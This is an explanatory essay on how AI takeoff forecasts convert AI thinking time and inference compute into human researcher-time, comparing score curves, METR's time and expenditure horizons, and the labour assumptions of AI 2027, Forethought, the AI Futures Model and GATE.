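# How AI thinking time is converted into researcher-time in takeoff forecasts

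## Accuracy curves, researcher-time and how one is converted into the other

A takeoff forecast estimates how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Takeoff is the period from that point until AI far exceeds human ability. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) keeps it apart from timelines, the better-known question of when AI will be able to do the research at all. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and R&D is research and development.)

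Forecasters take their models of takeoff from the economics of research. In those models, the main input is labour, measured by how many people work for how many hours, and the output is better technology. To use such a model, a forecaster has to state how much labour the AI systems supply in researcher-time, which means hours, months or years of human research work.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes computing power to process. Current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and when they work as agents they also run programs, look at the results and continue. An unbroken stretch of this work is called a run. A developer can use more computing power on a problem by letting a single run go on for longer (serial thinking) or by starting many instances of the same model at once (parallel copies). Experiments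 measure the effect of the extra computing power as a score, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right or the speed of a program it has rewritten. Plotting the score against computing power gives a score curve, but neither axis is in hours of human research.

The time agents spend running does not show how much researcher-time their work is worth. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. This is a fair measure of how heavily the company uses agents, but to get the same work done without them, OpenAI might have to hire far more or far fewer than 3.1 researchers per employee.

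### Where researcher-time enters a forecast

Many takeoff models are variants of one equation, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from it too. With experiment compute added, and in simplified form, it reads:

S′ = L^α · E^ζ · S^(1−d)

S is software efficiency. If S rises from 1 to 10, developers can train a model of a given ability with a tenth of the computing power. S′ is the speed at which S rises, L is research labour, and E is experiment compute, the computing power used to run AI experiments. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how much S′ increases with more labour and more experiment compute, respectively. The exponent d sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If d is 0.5 and software has become a hundred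 times more efficient, the same amounts of labour and experiment compute improve it at a tenth of the earlier percentage rate, because 100^(−0.5) is 0.1.

METR's version replaces E with total compute and adds a term for partial automation. Its exponents are educated guesses, with α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so doubling labour speeds up progress by about 7% to 27%. The equation also assumes that extra labour can make up for any shortage of experiment compute, which is unsettled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that labour and compute are good substitutes under one model of research, but not substitutes at all under another that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

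Researcher-time goes in at L. Cunningham and colleagues write the AI part of it as a number of effective researchers:

N = K · C^γ

K is inference compute, the computing power used to run AI systems rather than train them. C is the capability of the AI system, and γ (gamma) sets how much a better system is worth relative to more copies of a worse one. They call the step from capability to research effort the hardest of their model's three links to measure. In a companion note, METR (2026) likewise calls the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

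K has no exponent in the formula, which amounts to assuming that twice the inference compute gives twice the effective researchers, whether the extra compute runs a second copy or lets the first copy think for twice as long. Any discount for overlap between parallel workers comes afterwards, as in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), where an exponent λ (lambda) below 1 means that doubling the research effort less than doubles progress.

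### The agent curve and the human curve

A METR note of July 2026 sorts the possible ways of comparing agents with people, and it builds all of them from two functions:

s_A(x) = the agent's score after an expenditure of x

s_H(x) = the human's score after an expenditure of x

Expenditure can be measured in money, tokens or time, but a comparison needs the same unit on both sides. METR (2026) argues for money in *Expenditure Horizon*, because a laboratory choosing between an agent and an employee is choosing how to spend a budget, and because money can cover the cost of experiments. Dividing by a wage converts the money back into hours, but the result is a little awkward because it counts spending on experiments as researcher-time. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for a junior AI researcher, a $600 agent run counts as four hours, even if $450 went on experiments and only $150 on the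 agent's thinking.

For most current tasks, the curves differ in shape. Agents gain quickly and then level off, which is called saturation, while people start more slowly and keep gaining. METR draws the curves this way in its July note and says the pattern could change. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains the levelling-off by comparing the agent to a robot picking apples. The robot picks faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches, so its harvest approaches a ceiling however long it works or however many times it goes over the tree. The person can keep picking to the top.

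An agent curve also depends on how the experimenter uses x. According to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one long attempt on a fixed token budget leaves room to explore and fix mistakes, while several short ones raise the chance that at least one succeeds. The same x can therefore produce different scores. Knowing the budget in advance also matters. Someone with a week for a problem will start differently from someone with a day, so the score halfway through a long run may differ from the score of a run that had half the budget from the start.

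Some of the measures in METR's note use only the agent curve: the score at a fixed budget, the score at the plateau, the cost of reaching a set score, and the slope. These are useful for comparing models, but they can't be converted into researcher-time because they include no data on human performance.

### Three conversions

The most direct conversion is to give the agent a budget x, note its score, and look up how long a person would take to get equally far. In symbols this is

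s_H⁻¹(s_A(x))

where s_H⁻¹ is the human curve read backwards, from score to expenditure. If the expenditure is in hours, the result is human-equivalent time. Someone must have observed people for long enough to reach the agent's score, which is expensive. Many evaluations therefore settle for one point on the human curve, such as the score a person reaches in 8 or 40 hours, and record only whether the agent beats it.

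The expenditure horizon is the largest budget x at which the agent does at least as well as humans given the same budget, so that s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x). METR's first measurements, on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, range from $0 to $3,300. The horizon has no finite value if the agent stays ahead at every budget. When the two curves have similar slopes, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way.

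One can also fix a score s and divide the human cost of reaching it by the agent's cost:

s_H⁻¹(s) / s_A⁻¹(s)

This relative cost is meaningful even where agents are ahead at every budget, but not for a score above the agent's ceiling, because the agent can't reach that score with any amount of spending.

### An invented example

Take a made-up task whose score has no upper limit, and let x be in hours of equal cost, so that an hour of the agent and an hour of the person cost the same. The curves are

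s_H(x) = 10√x

s_A(x) = 40(1 − e^(−x))

The person scores 10 after one hour, 20 after four and 30 after nine. The agent's score rises steeply at first and never passes 40. Dividing a score by 10 and squaring the result gives the number of hours the person needs to reach it.

After one hour the agent has 40 × (1 − 0.368) = 25.3 points. A person gets to 25.3 points in 2.53² = 6.4 hours, so the agent-hour is worth 6.4 human hours. Other budgets give other rates:

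| Agent-hours | Agent's score | Human hours for the same score | Human hours per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 25.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 34.6 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 39.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 40.0 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 40.0 | 16.0 | 1.0 |

The agent and the person score practically the same at sixteen hours, so that is the expenditure horizon. The definition uses the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person, not the first point where the curves cross, because the person is also ahead for the first four minutes. A forecaster who wants to replace a month of research work, say 170 hours, can't find an equivalent budget for the agent, because a person scores 130 in that time and the agent never scores above 40 on any budget.

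Relative cost presents the same rates by score. A person needs 1 hour to score 10 points and the agent needs 0.29 hours, a ratio of 3.5. The ratio is 6.5 at 30 points and 4.1 at 39, and there is no ratio from 40 points upwards. METR's note also measures the most that a manager could save over human labour by starting with the agent and handing the task to a person partway. Here the best time to switch is after 3.4 agent-hours, when the agent has done work that would take a person 15 hours and so saved 11.6 hours of spending. After that, the next hour of spending buys more work from the person than from the agent.

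"One AI hour equals N human hours" is therefore true only at a particular budget. N is the same at every budget only if the agent's curve is the human curve stretched or compressed horizontally. If the agent's curve were 10√(6x), for example, it would be the human curve compressed by a factor of six, and every agent-hour would be worth six human hours. In an intermediate case, s_A(x) equals s_H(c·x^β) for some constant c, so human-equivalent time is c·x^β and grows by about β% for each 1% of extra spending. When spending is measured in tokens, β (beta) is the time elasticity, and a value of 1 means a steady conversion rate. In the invented example, the elasticity falls from about 1.2 at one hour to about 0.15 at four.

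Ignoring this can cause large errors. Suppose a company has 1,000 agent-hours and multiplies them by the one-hour rate to get 6,400 human hours, more than three years of one person's work. That is correct if it spends one hour on each of a thousand separate tasks of this kind. If it spends all 1,000 hours on a single run at one task, it gets the equivalent of 16 human hours. A person who spent 6,400 hours on that task would score 800. If a thousand copies each work on the same task for an hour, the result can't be determined from the two curves alone, because it depends on whether the copies find different things or the same ones.

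### What the score counts

The example works because its vertical axis is a continuous score on one task, like the percentage by which a program runs faster. Each level of such a score can be matched to the number of hours a person needs to reach it, though the hours per point vary. In the example, the first ten points took a person one hour, and the ten from 30 to 40 took seven. Most published curves have something else on the vertical axis.

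An accuracy curve is often an average over a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) score a run on most of their benchmarks as 0 until the model submits a correct answer, and as 1 from then on. They then average the scores over all the tasks and over repeated runs of each. This average climbs smoothly as the model uses more tokens because more tasks go from 0 to 1, not because the work on any one task gradually improves. A rise from 50% to 60% on a hundred tasks means ten more solved. That gain equals 100 minutes of a person's work if each task would take them ten minutes, and 100 hours if each would take ten hours.

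In its July note, METR expresses reservations about using the benchmark average as a score, but says it may work if all the tasks are equally valuable or if every agent finds the same tasks hard. McFadyen and colleagues credit the best answer in a run, even when the model later replaces it with a worse one, so their curves cannot fall. When they counted the first or the last answer instead, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so when a curve flattens near the top, the model may just have few tasks left to solve, in which case the flattening is no evidence about how it would do on longer work.

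On a single pass-or-fail task, the vertical axis is the probability of success. A 50% chance of solving a ten-hour task produces ten hours of work half the time and nothing the other half, so it shouldn't be counted as five hours. A failure can even have negative value if a colleague has to find the mistake. When failures are easy to spot and attempts are independent, we can divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success, so a $10 attempt with a 50% chance comes to $20 per solution. This doesn't work without an easy way to check the results. As METR's note points out, going from 95% to 100% reliability can also matter far more than going from 40% to 45%.

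METR's best-known measure takes another route from probabilities to human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which rests on tasks of known length for people. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. For each model, an S-shaped logistic curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human completion time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For any other success rate p, METR (2026), in a March note on modelling assumptions, gives a formula:

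horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/k)

Here h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the 80% horizon is 2 hours, so the horizon estimated from the same test results depends on the reliability required.

The horizontal axis of that fit is the length of the task, not how long the agent ran, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an hour of running yields eight hours of work. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limits, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, which is different from the time an AI can work alone. According to the same note, converting a horizon into a research speed-up would require measuring how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing the rest by hand, using usage logs or screen recordings.

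## How published forecasts count AI researchers

Most takeoff forecasters assume an AI workforce of a given size, such as thirty copies for every human researcher, rather than waiting for usage logs. They then estimate how much faster research would go at a company that had this workforce. The assumption replaces a conversion from thinking time to researcher-time, because it sets how much human labour an AI system counts as without first estimating how many tokens the work would take.

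### Thirty times the agents at thirty times the speed

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Its supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), defines the scenario's milestones in units of AI labour. A company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all AI research, including choosing experiments.

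Speed here means how quickly an agent finishes a task. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the agents need not write or think 30 times as fast as a person. An agent that thinks 10 times as fast qualifies if it needs only a third as much thinking as a person, while one that thinks 100 times as fast but wastes nine-tenths of its thinking finishes only 10 times as fast and does not qualify. This definition is sensible because the 30-fold speedup already accounts for how much thinking a task takes. But the amount of thinking still affects whether 5% of the company's computing power is enough, because the more tokens a task takes, the fewer agents the company can run at the required speed.

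Kokotajlo and Lifland expect OpenBrain to have computing power equivalent to ten million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) in 2027. They estimate that 5% of this would run 200,000 copies of the company's AI, each at about 400 tokens per second. They equate this workforce to 50,000 agents that finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans, but they don't show how they calculated the equivalence.

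The forecast's figures imply a conversion rate between tokens and researcher-time, which depends on how much speed is worth relative to copies. If the two are interchangeable, 50,000 agents at 30 times human speed do the work of 1.5 million people. For 200,000 copies to match that, each has to finish tasks 7.5 times as fast as a top researcher. At 400 tokens per second, that is 192,000 tokens for each hour of a top researcher's work. If speed is worth more than copies, each copy has to be faster. With a parallelization exponent of 0.5, for example, four times as many copies have only twice the effect, so each copy has to work at 15 times human speed and uses 96,000 tokens per hour of human work. Neither conversion rate is based on a measurement.

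AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on computing power, describes a deployment of around 300,000 copies at about 20 times human thinking speed. Its table pairs 300,000 copies with 230 tokens per second, which puts human thinking at 11 or 12 tokens per second. By that standard, 400 tokens per second is about 35 times human thinking speed. A copy that thinks 35 times as fast as a person but finishes tasks 7.5 to 15 times as fast is using two to five times as much thought per task. So the step from 200,000 copies to 50,000 agents may include a discount for inefficient thinking, or 50,000 may just have been chosen as a round number.

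Hardware also imposes a trade-off between the speed of copies and their number. The forecasters calculate it for 1,000 of the chips they expect in 2027, running a model with ten trillion parameters. If the company runs as many copies as memory allows, it gets 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If it instead spreads each instance of the model over ten chips and gives it only ten requests at a time, it gets 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is then 30 times as fast, but total output drops from 19.8 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. A company would accept that loss only if one fast researcher is worth a good deal more than many slow ones. AI 2027 assumes a roughly even preference for speed and copies in 2027, with a shift towards speed in 2028 as each extra copy adds less.

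The estimate of the progress multiplier (how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it) also gives more weight to researchers' speed than to their number. Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagine every researcher working 30 times as fast. After a discount for scarce experiment compute, based on informal surveys, they estimate that this makes software progress 7 times as fast (30^0.57). Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 3 (30^0.32). They then guess at a gain from making everyone as good as the best researcher and a loss from the copies sharing the same blind spots, which brings the total to 26, rounded to 25. For the superhuman coder, they estimate that coding about 100 times as fast gives a multiplier of 5, because the company still has to choose experiments and wait for them to run.

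### Thinking faster or finishing faster

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, also use the same two factors of 30, but they define speed differently. In their starting scenario, 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system thinks at 30 times human speed. They multiply the two numbers to get a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour.

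This holds only if a minute of AI thought is worth a minute of human thought. Calling the AI "equally capable" assumes this, at least if the term covers what a system gets out of a week of thinking as well as a minute. In a footnote, Davidson and Houlden concede that real systems will have very different strengths from people. They instead define the AI they have in mind as whatever speeds up progress as much as 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast would.

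The sources describe AI speed in different ways, but use the same numbers without adjustment. One of the surveys behind both forecasts asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague "working 30 times as fast". Their estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply these estimates to agents that finish tasks 30 times as fast, while Davidson and Houlden apply them to systems that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden also use AI 2027's figure of 21 (7 for speed times 3 for copies) as an estimate for exactly their own scenario. If long thinking runs into diminishing returns, systems that think 30 times as fast supply less labour than agents that finish tasks 30 times as fast.

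Davidson and Houlden also calculate the initial speed-up from a simple model of research. In the notation of the research equation above, it reads:

growth rate of S = L^α · E^(1−α) · S^(−d)

L = (number of copies)^λ · speed

With the median values of 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the growth rate by 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5 = 5.5. Together they multiply it by about 15. Even within the model, the speed-up from a 900-fold increase in labour depends on how the increase is split between copies and speed. It would be 900^0.3 = 7.7 if the increase came entirely from extra copies, and 900^0.5 = 30 if it came entirely from faster thinking. The simulations draw the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

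From then on, labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, because better software lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden express every software improvement as an equivalent increase in parallel copies. Software efficiency has doubled when the same computing power runs twice as many copies, or when another improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the copies would. By the equation above, doubling thinking speed is equivalent to running 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, times as many copies.

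Forecasts also need an exchange rate between smarter models and more copies. If developers become twice as efficient at training, they can use the gain to train a better model. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings of the old model's copies would be equally useful. They find about 1.7 in toy machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 in studies of human productivity, and settle on 2, so the better model is worth four times as many copies. This rate is used to calculate r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up over time if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They start from an r of 1.4, estimated from computer vision, and multiply it by 2 to account for smarter models, which gives 2.8.

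Davidson and Houlden next account for longer reasoning by raising r from 2.8 to about 4 for improvements made after a model's main training. These include better prompting, tools and the methods behind OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. They chose the factor of about 1.45 by judgement, because these improvements could allow faster thinking but their returns might diminish steeply. A score curve could inform that choice. They then lower the median to 1.2 through several adjustments, mostly because computing power is fixed in their scenario. This is not far above the value at which progress stops accelerating.

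They picture the end of such a takeoff using AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess about what a million-fold increase in effective compute would bring. Effective compute is the computing power that developers would need to train an equally good model with today's methods. Greenblatt guesses that the increase would give 1,000 times as many copies, which would think 4 times as fast and also be much more capable. A company would go from 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed to 30 million at 120 times. Nearly all of the quantified increase is in the number of copies, which the model discounts with λ.

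### Coding labour in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced the models behind AI 2027 with the AI Futures Model. They no longer stipulate a workforce, at least not for coding. The company has a stock of inference compute for its AI coders and divides it among many kinds of coding task. With the symbols fitted to those used so far, the labour on task i is

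G_i = H_i + η_i · K_i

where H_i is human labour, K_i is the inference compute spent on the task, and η_i (eta) is how much labour the AI supplies per unit of that compute. η_i is zero until the best model's effective compute reaches the level at which AI can do the task. After that it rises as a power of effective compute.

An average that gives most weight to the worst-supplied tasks then combines all of them into total coding labour:

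L = (average of G_i^(−2))^(−1/2)

Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks and supplies 100 times as much labour on them as people did, while the human coders move to the other half and double the labour there. Total coding labour then rises only 2.8-fold, because the tasks that people still do limit the total.

The next step discounts for parallel work:

serial labour = L^λ, with λ about 0.5

The forecasters call the proportional increase in L the parallel uplift. It measures how many more engineers, along with the staff to coordinate them, would be as useful as the AI. Serial uplift measures how much faster the existing engineers would have to work for the same effect. With λ at 0.5, it is the square root of the parallel uplift. For AI at the start of 2026, the forecasters' median parallel uplift was 1.8, equivalent to having 80% more engineers or having the same engineers work 34% faster.

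Serial and parallel uplift are easy to confuse in a survey. An engineer who reports being twice as fast with AI may mean that each piece of work takes half as long, which is a serial uplift of 2 and a parallel uplift of 4. Another may mean that several agents working side by side get twice as much done in a week, which is a parallel uplift of 2. The distinction has mattered more since the August 2026 revision, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), in which coding uplift became the forecasters' preferred way of predicting when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding. Their evidence includes an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 with a geometric mean of 4 and a METR experiment that measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2. They also keep the old method, which extrapolates METR's time horizon, but give it less weight. Both the time horizon and the uplift help to set the level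 of effective compute at which AI can take over all the coding, but neither measures how much labour an AI supplies per token.

Serial labour combines with experiment compute, E, into experiment throughput:

X = [a · (E^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) · (L^λ)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ about −0.155

The weight a sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and the exponent 0.65 gives experiment compute its own diminishing returns. If ρ (rho) were 0, enough labour could make up for any shortage of experiment compute. A negative ρ limits how far extra labour can raise throughput with experiment compute fixed, though at −0.155 the limit is high. With equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, ten times as much serial labour raises throughput 2.9-fold, a thousand times as much raises it 13-fold, and no amount raises it more than about 88-fold. Because λ is 0.5, getting ten times the serial labour requires a hundred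 times the coding labour.

The last factor is research taste, T, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results:

S′ = T · X · S^(1−d)

Research taste multiplies the value of every experiment and isn't discounted for work done in parallel. The AI's taste rises with its effective compute, at a rate the forecasters estimate separately. In this model, an AI that spends a week choosing an experiment has the same taste as one that spends a minute.

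A score curve would belong in the term η_i · K_i. Like the formula of Cunningham and colleagues, this term counts a longer run the same way as a second agent. Both are then adjusted by λ, a discount for people getting in each other's way. The model therefore undervalues one long run if it is better than two short ones, and counts labour that a run doesn't supply if its score has already plateaued.

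The forecasters are aware of part of this problem. With median settings, the model's coding uplift reaches 32 at the point where AI can do all the coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* puts the true figure somewhat lower, because companies can also use AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people, and the model leaves this out. A laboratory might well let an agent use ten times the tokens that seem reasonable if doing so saves an engineer an afternoon of work. How often that is worthwhile depends on the shape of the agent's score curve.

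### A model without AI workers

The February 2026 model from METR simplifies the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8, and one of the things to go is the count of AI labour. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do a fraction f of them, the human labour L is concentrated on the remaining 1 − f, and each of those tasks gets

L / (1 − f)

The AI also supplies labour in proportion to compute and software efficiency, but the amount doesn't affect the result. METR assumes that AI does any task within its reach so much faster than people that it never delays the others, and that extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. AI labour is therefore worth only the human labour it frees. METR's range for f in January 2026 is 0.25 to 0.5, which multiplies effective human labour by 1.33 to 2. At 0.9, the multiplier would be 10.

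On these assumptions, giving an agent more tokens for a task it can already do has no benefit. More thinking helps only if it lets the agent do another task, so a score curve would belong in f, the share of tasks automated. At present f follows an S-shaped curve that depends on software efficiency and available computing power. Raising it from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The formula doesn't include the token budget of a single run. Yet an agent that fails at a task with a million tokens may succeed with a hundred million, in which case the share of automated tasks depends on both how good the company's best model is and how much the company is willing to spend on each task.

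METR calls several of the model's assumptions deliberately conservative. One is that f never reaches 1, so some human work always remains. The assumption about speed isn't conservative in the same way, because if AI needs very long runs for the hardest tasks it can do, those runs could become a bottleneck.

### Paying with inference for missing training

Another way to value extra thinking is to estimate how much training it can replace. This approach grew out of models of the whole economy. Tom Davidson's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* (2023) has three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research, and software research, and each combines capital, human labour and effective compute. The largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

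Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds on Davidson's approach to automation and gives the AI's labour a unit, the digital worker. The number of digital workers on a task is the number of people who would be needed to do the same amount of it:

N_i = K_i / R_i

K_i is the inference compute spent on task i per unit of time, and R_i is the amount that one digital worker needs. For a model with enough training for the task, R_i is at its minimum, which rises exponentially with the task's complexity. For a model with less training, the requirement is higher:

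R_i = minimum · (training needed / training received)^m

The exponent m is the number of factors of 10 by which inference compute must increase to make up for each factor of 10 saved in training. An estimate from 2026 puts m at about 1.4. A model with a tenth of the training that a task requires would then need 10^1.4, or about 25 times, the inference compute, so computing power that would have run 1,000 digital workers would run about 40. With a hundredth of the training, it would run fewer than two.

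*GATE* also limits how far extra inference can substitute for training. With a hypothetical cap of 100 times the minimum inference and an m of 1.4, a model could do tasks that call for up to 100^(1/1.4), or about 27, times as much training as it received. It could not do tasks that call for more than that, however much compute was available to run it.

Inverting the formula gives the returns to thinking. If a model spends ι (iota) times the minimum inference on a task, it performs like a model with ι^(1/m) times its training, up to the limit. When m is 1.4, ten times the inference is equivalent to about five times the training. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line that suddenly goes flat, a crude version of the curves experimenters draw. But the vertical axis is in training compute. Converting it into researcher-time would still require the human curve, to show how long a person needs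 to match the better-trained model. Extra inference also can't help with a research project if no currently feasible amount of training would prepare a model for it.

How a company divides its computing power depends partly on how much extra training reduces the inference needed for a fixed amount of work. If that inference is proportional to training^(−m), the company minimizes total compute by using m times as much for training as for inference. At m = 1.4, that is 58% for training and 42% for inference. This agrees fairly well with *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites estimates that the best division is around even.

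*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures AI research effort in "effective" human researchers who work remotely. AI effort equals human effort when AI contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. As a baseline, the paper treats all progress as extra copies. Inference becomes about 10 times as efficient each year and the computing power for it grows about 2.5-fold, so the AI workforce grows about 25-fold. The paper also notes that a company could use twice the inference compute to double each AI researcher's serial reasoning time instead of the number of researchers.

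### The models compared

None of these models includes a curve showing how scores change with the number of tokens used. GATE comes closest, with its tradeoff between inference and training. In the others, the returns to longer thinking are part of a definition or follow from an assumption about another quantity.

| Model | Unit of AI labour | Treatment of speed | Treatment of copies | Assumed returns to thinking |
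|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Agent that finishes tasks 30 times as fast as the best human | 30 times the speed gives 7 times the progress | 30 times the number gives 3 times the progress | Included in the definition of speed |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Researcher of equal ability thinking at human speed | 30 times the speed gives 5.5 times the progress | 30 times the number gives 2.8 times the progress | A minute of AI thought equals a minute of human thought |
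| AI Futures Model | Coding labour per unit of inference compute | No separate term; taste does not depend on thinking time | Total coding labour raised to the power 0.5 | Proportional to compute on each automated task, before the parallel discount |
| Simpler model (METR) | Human labour freed by automation | Always fast enough on automated tasks | Never scarce on automated tasks | No gain from extra thinking on automated tasks; no effect on which tasks are automated |
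| Davidson's 2023 model | Effective compute | No separate term | No separate term | No separate curve; effective compute is one input to production |
| *GATE* | Digital worker | No separate term | Proportional to inference compute | Power law in place of missing training, up to a limit |

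## The view that longer thinking replaces human working time at a steady rate

In the AI Futures Model and *GATE*, doubling the inference compute on a task that AI can do doubles the labour the AI supplies. A good argument for this is that bigger jobs take more steps, whether a human or an AI does them, and an AI uses tokens for each step. If a two-hour job has about twice as many steps as a one-hour job, it should take about twice as many tokens, and a forecaster could divide the tokens a company uses by a fixed number to get hours of human work.

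This view builds on Ryan Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published in February 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The compute that models use per task has risen steeply since they began to reason at length, and Greenblatt separates two causes. Models now do larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them. They may also use more compute for each hour of human work they replace. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for this second cause, which raises the AI's cost relative to a person's. A company can raise that ratio only until the AI costs more than it is worth, so progress from inference scaling eventually stops. Progress from doing larger jobs at the same ratio has no such limit.

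### The linear range

Greenblatt pictures a chart with the budget for a task on the horizontal axis and the 50% time horizon on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The line for people is straight with a slope of 1, which follows from how the chart measures task length. A task's length is the time in which a randomly chosen person from a reference group has a 50% chance of finishing it, so doubling the hours doubles both the time horizon and the wages. Greenblatt expects an AI model's curve to start with roughly the same slope and then bend.

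In the linear range, doubling the compute doubles the length of task an AI can complete. The time elasticity β is 1, and an hour of human work corresponds to a fixed number of tokens. Beyond that range, extra compute helps much less. Where work is easy to check, as when an agent speeds up a program, Greenblatt guesses that 8 times the compute might allow tasks twice as long, which makes β equal to log 2 / log 8, or one third. On other kinds of task, extra compute beyond the linear range may not increase the length at all.

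Beyond the linear range, a model can quickly lose its price advantage over humans. Suppose a hypothetical model's linear range ends at four-hour tasks, which it completes for $10 each, or $2.50 per human hour. If each doubling of task length requires 8 times the compute, an eight-hour task costs $80, a 16-hour task $640 and a 32-hour task $5,120. After these three doublings, the model's price has risen from one-sixtieth of the $150 per hour METR assumes for a junior AI researcher to $160 per human hour.

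Greenblatt drew the chart from made-up data to show the expected shape. In the chart, a better model does tasks a little more cheaply and, more importantly, stays on the straight line for longer. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended heavily on using far more compute relative to human cost.

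A takeoff model from October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has a variable for each of these improvements. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output of a unit of compute on those tasks. The model multiplies compute by efficiency to get a number of researcher-equivalents, with no discount for long tasks. If this conversion is right, a forecaster mostly needs to know how fast efficiency grows. Estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of ten, and knowing it precisely would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether AI progress can accelerate on fixed hardware.

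The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the early part of the curve is better than linear. In a reply to Greenblatt's post, Ord judged by eye that some models' measured curves start with a slope of 5 or more, which means that doubling the budget would let the model complete tasks at least 32 times as long. Part of this steepness may come from using human time as the scale for task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's horizons on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small gain in ability can raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Difficulty rises much more between 30 minutes and 5 hours than between 3 and 30 minutes, although both are tenfold increases. A β measured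 on short tasks is therefore likely to be too high for long ones.

### Three per cent of human cost

A later Redwood analysis uses METR's public data to check whether the cost ratio has stayed level. The data include the number of tokens in each run and the cost of paying a person to do the same task. They don't separate the tokens a model read from the tokens it wrote, which have different prices, so the analysis applies the average of the two prices to all tokens. For each model, it finds the median ratio of AI cost to human cost on the tasks the model solved that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon. This median is about 3% for current frontier models, and it shows no upward trend from model to model, although horizons grew from minutes to hours.

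The analysis also considers the case where companies won't pay more than a set fraction of the human cost. The length of the longest task that a model had at least a 50% chance of finishing within the cap still doubled about every three months, even with caps as low as one thirty-second of the human cost, so expensive runs on long tasks can't have been driving the trend.

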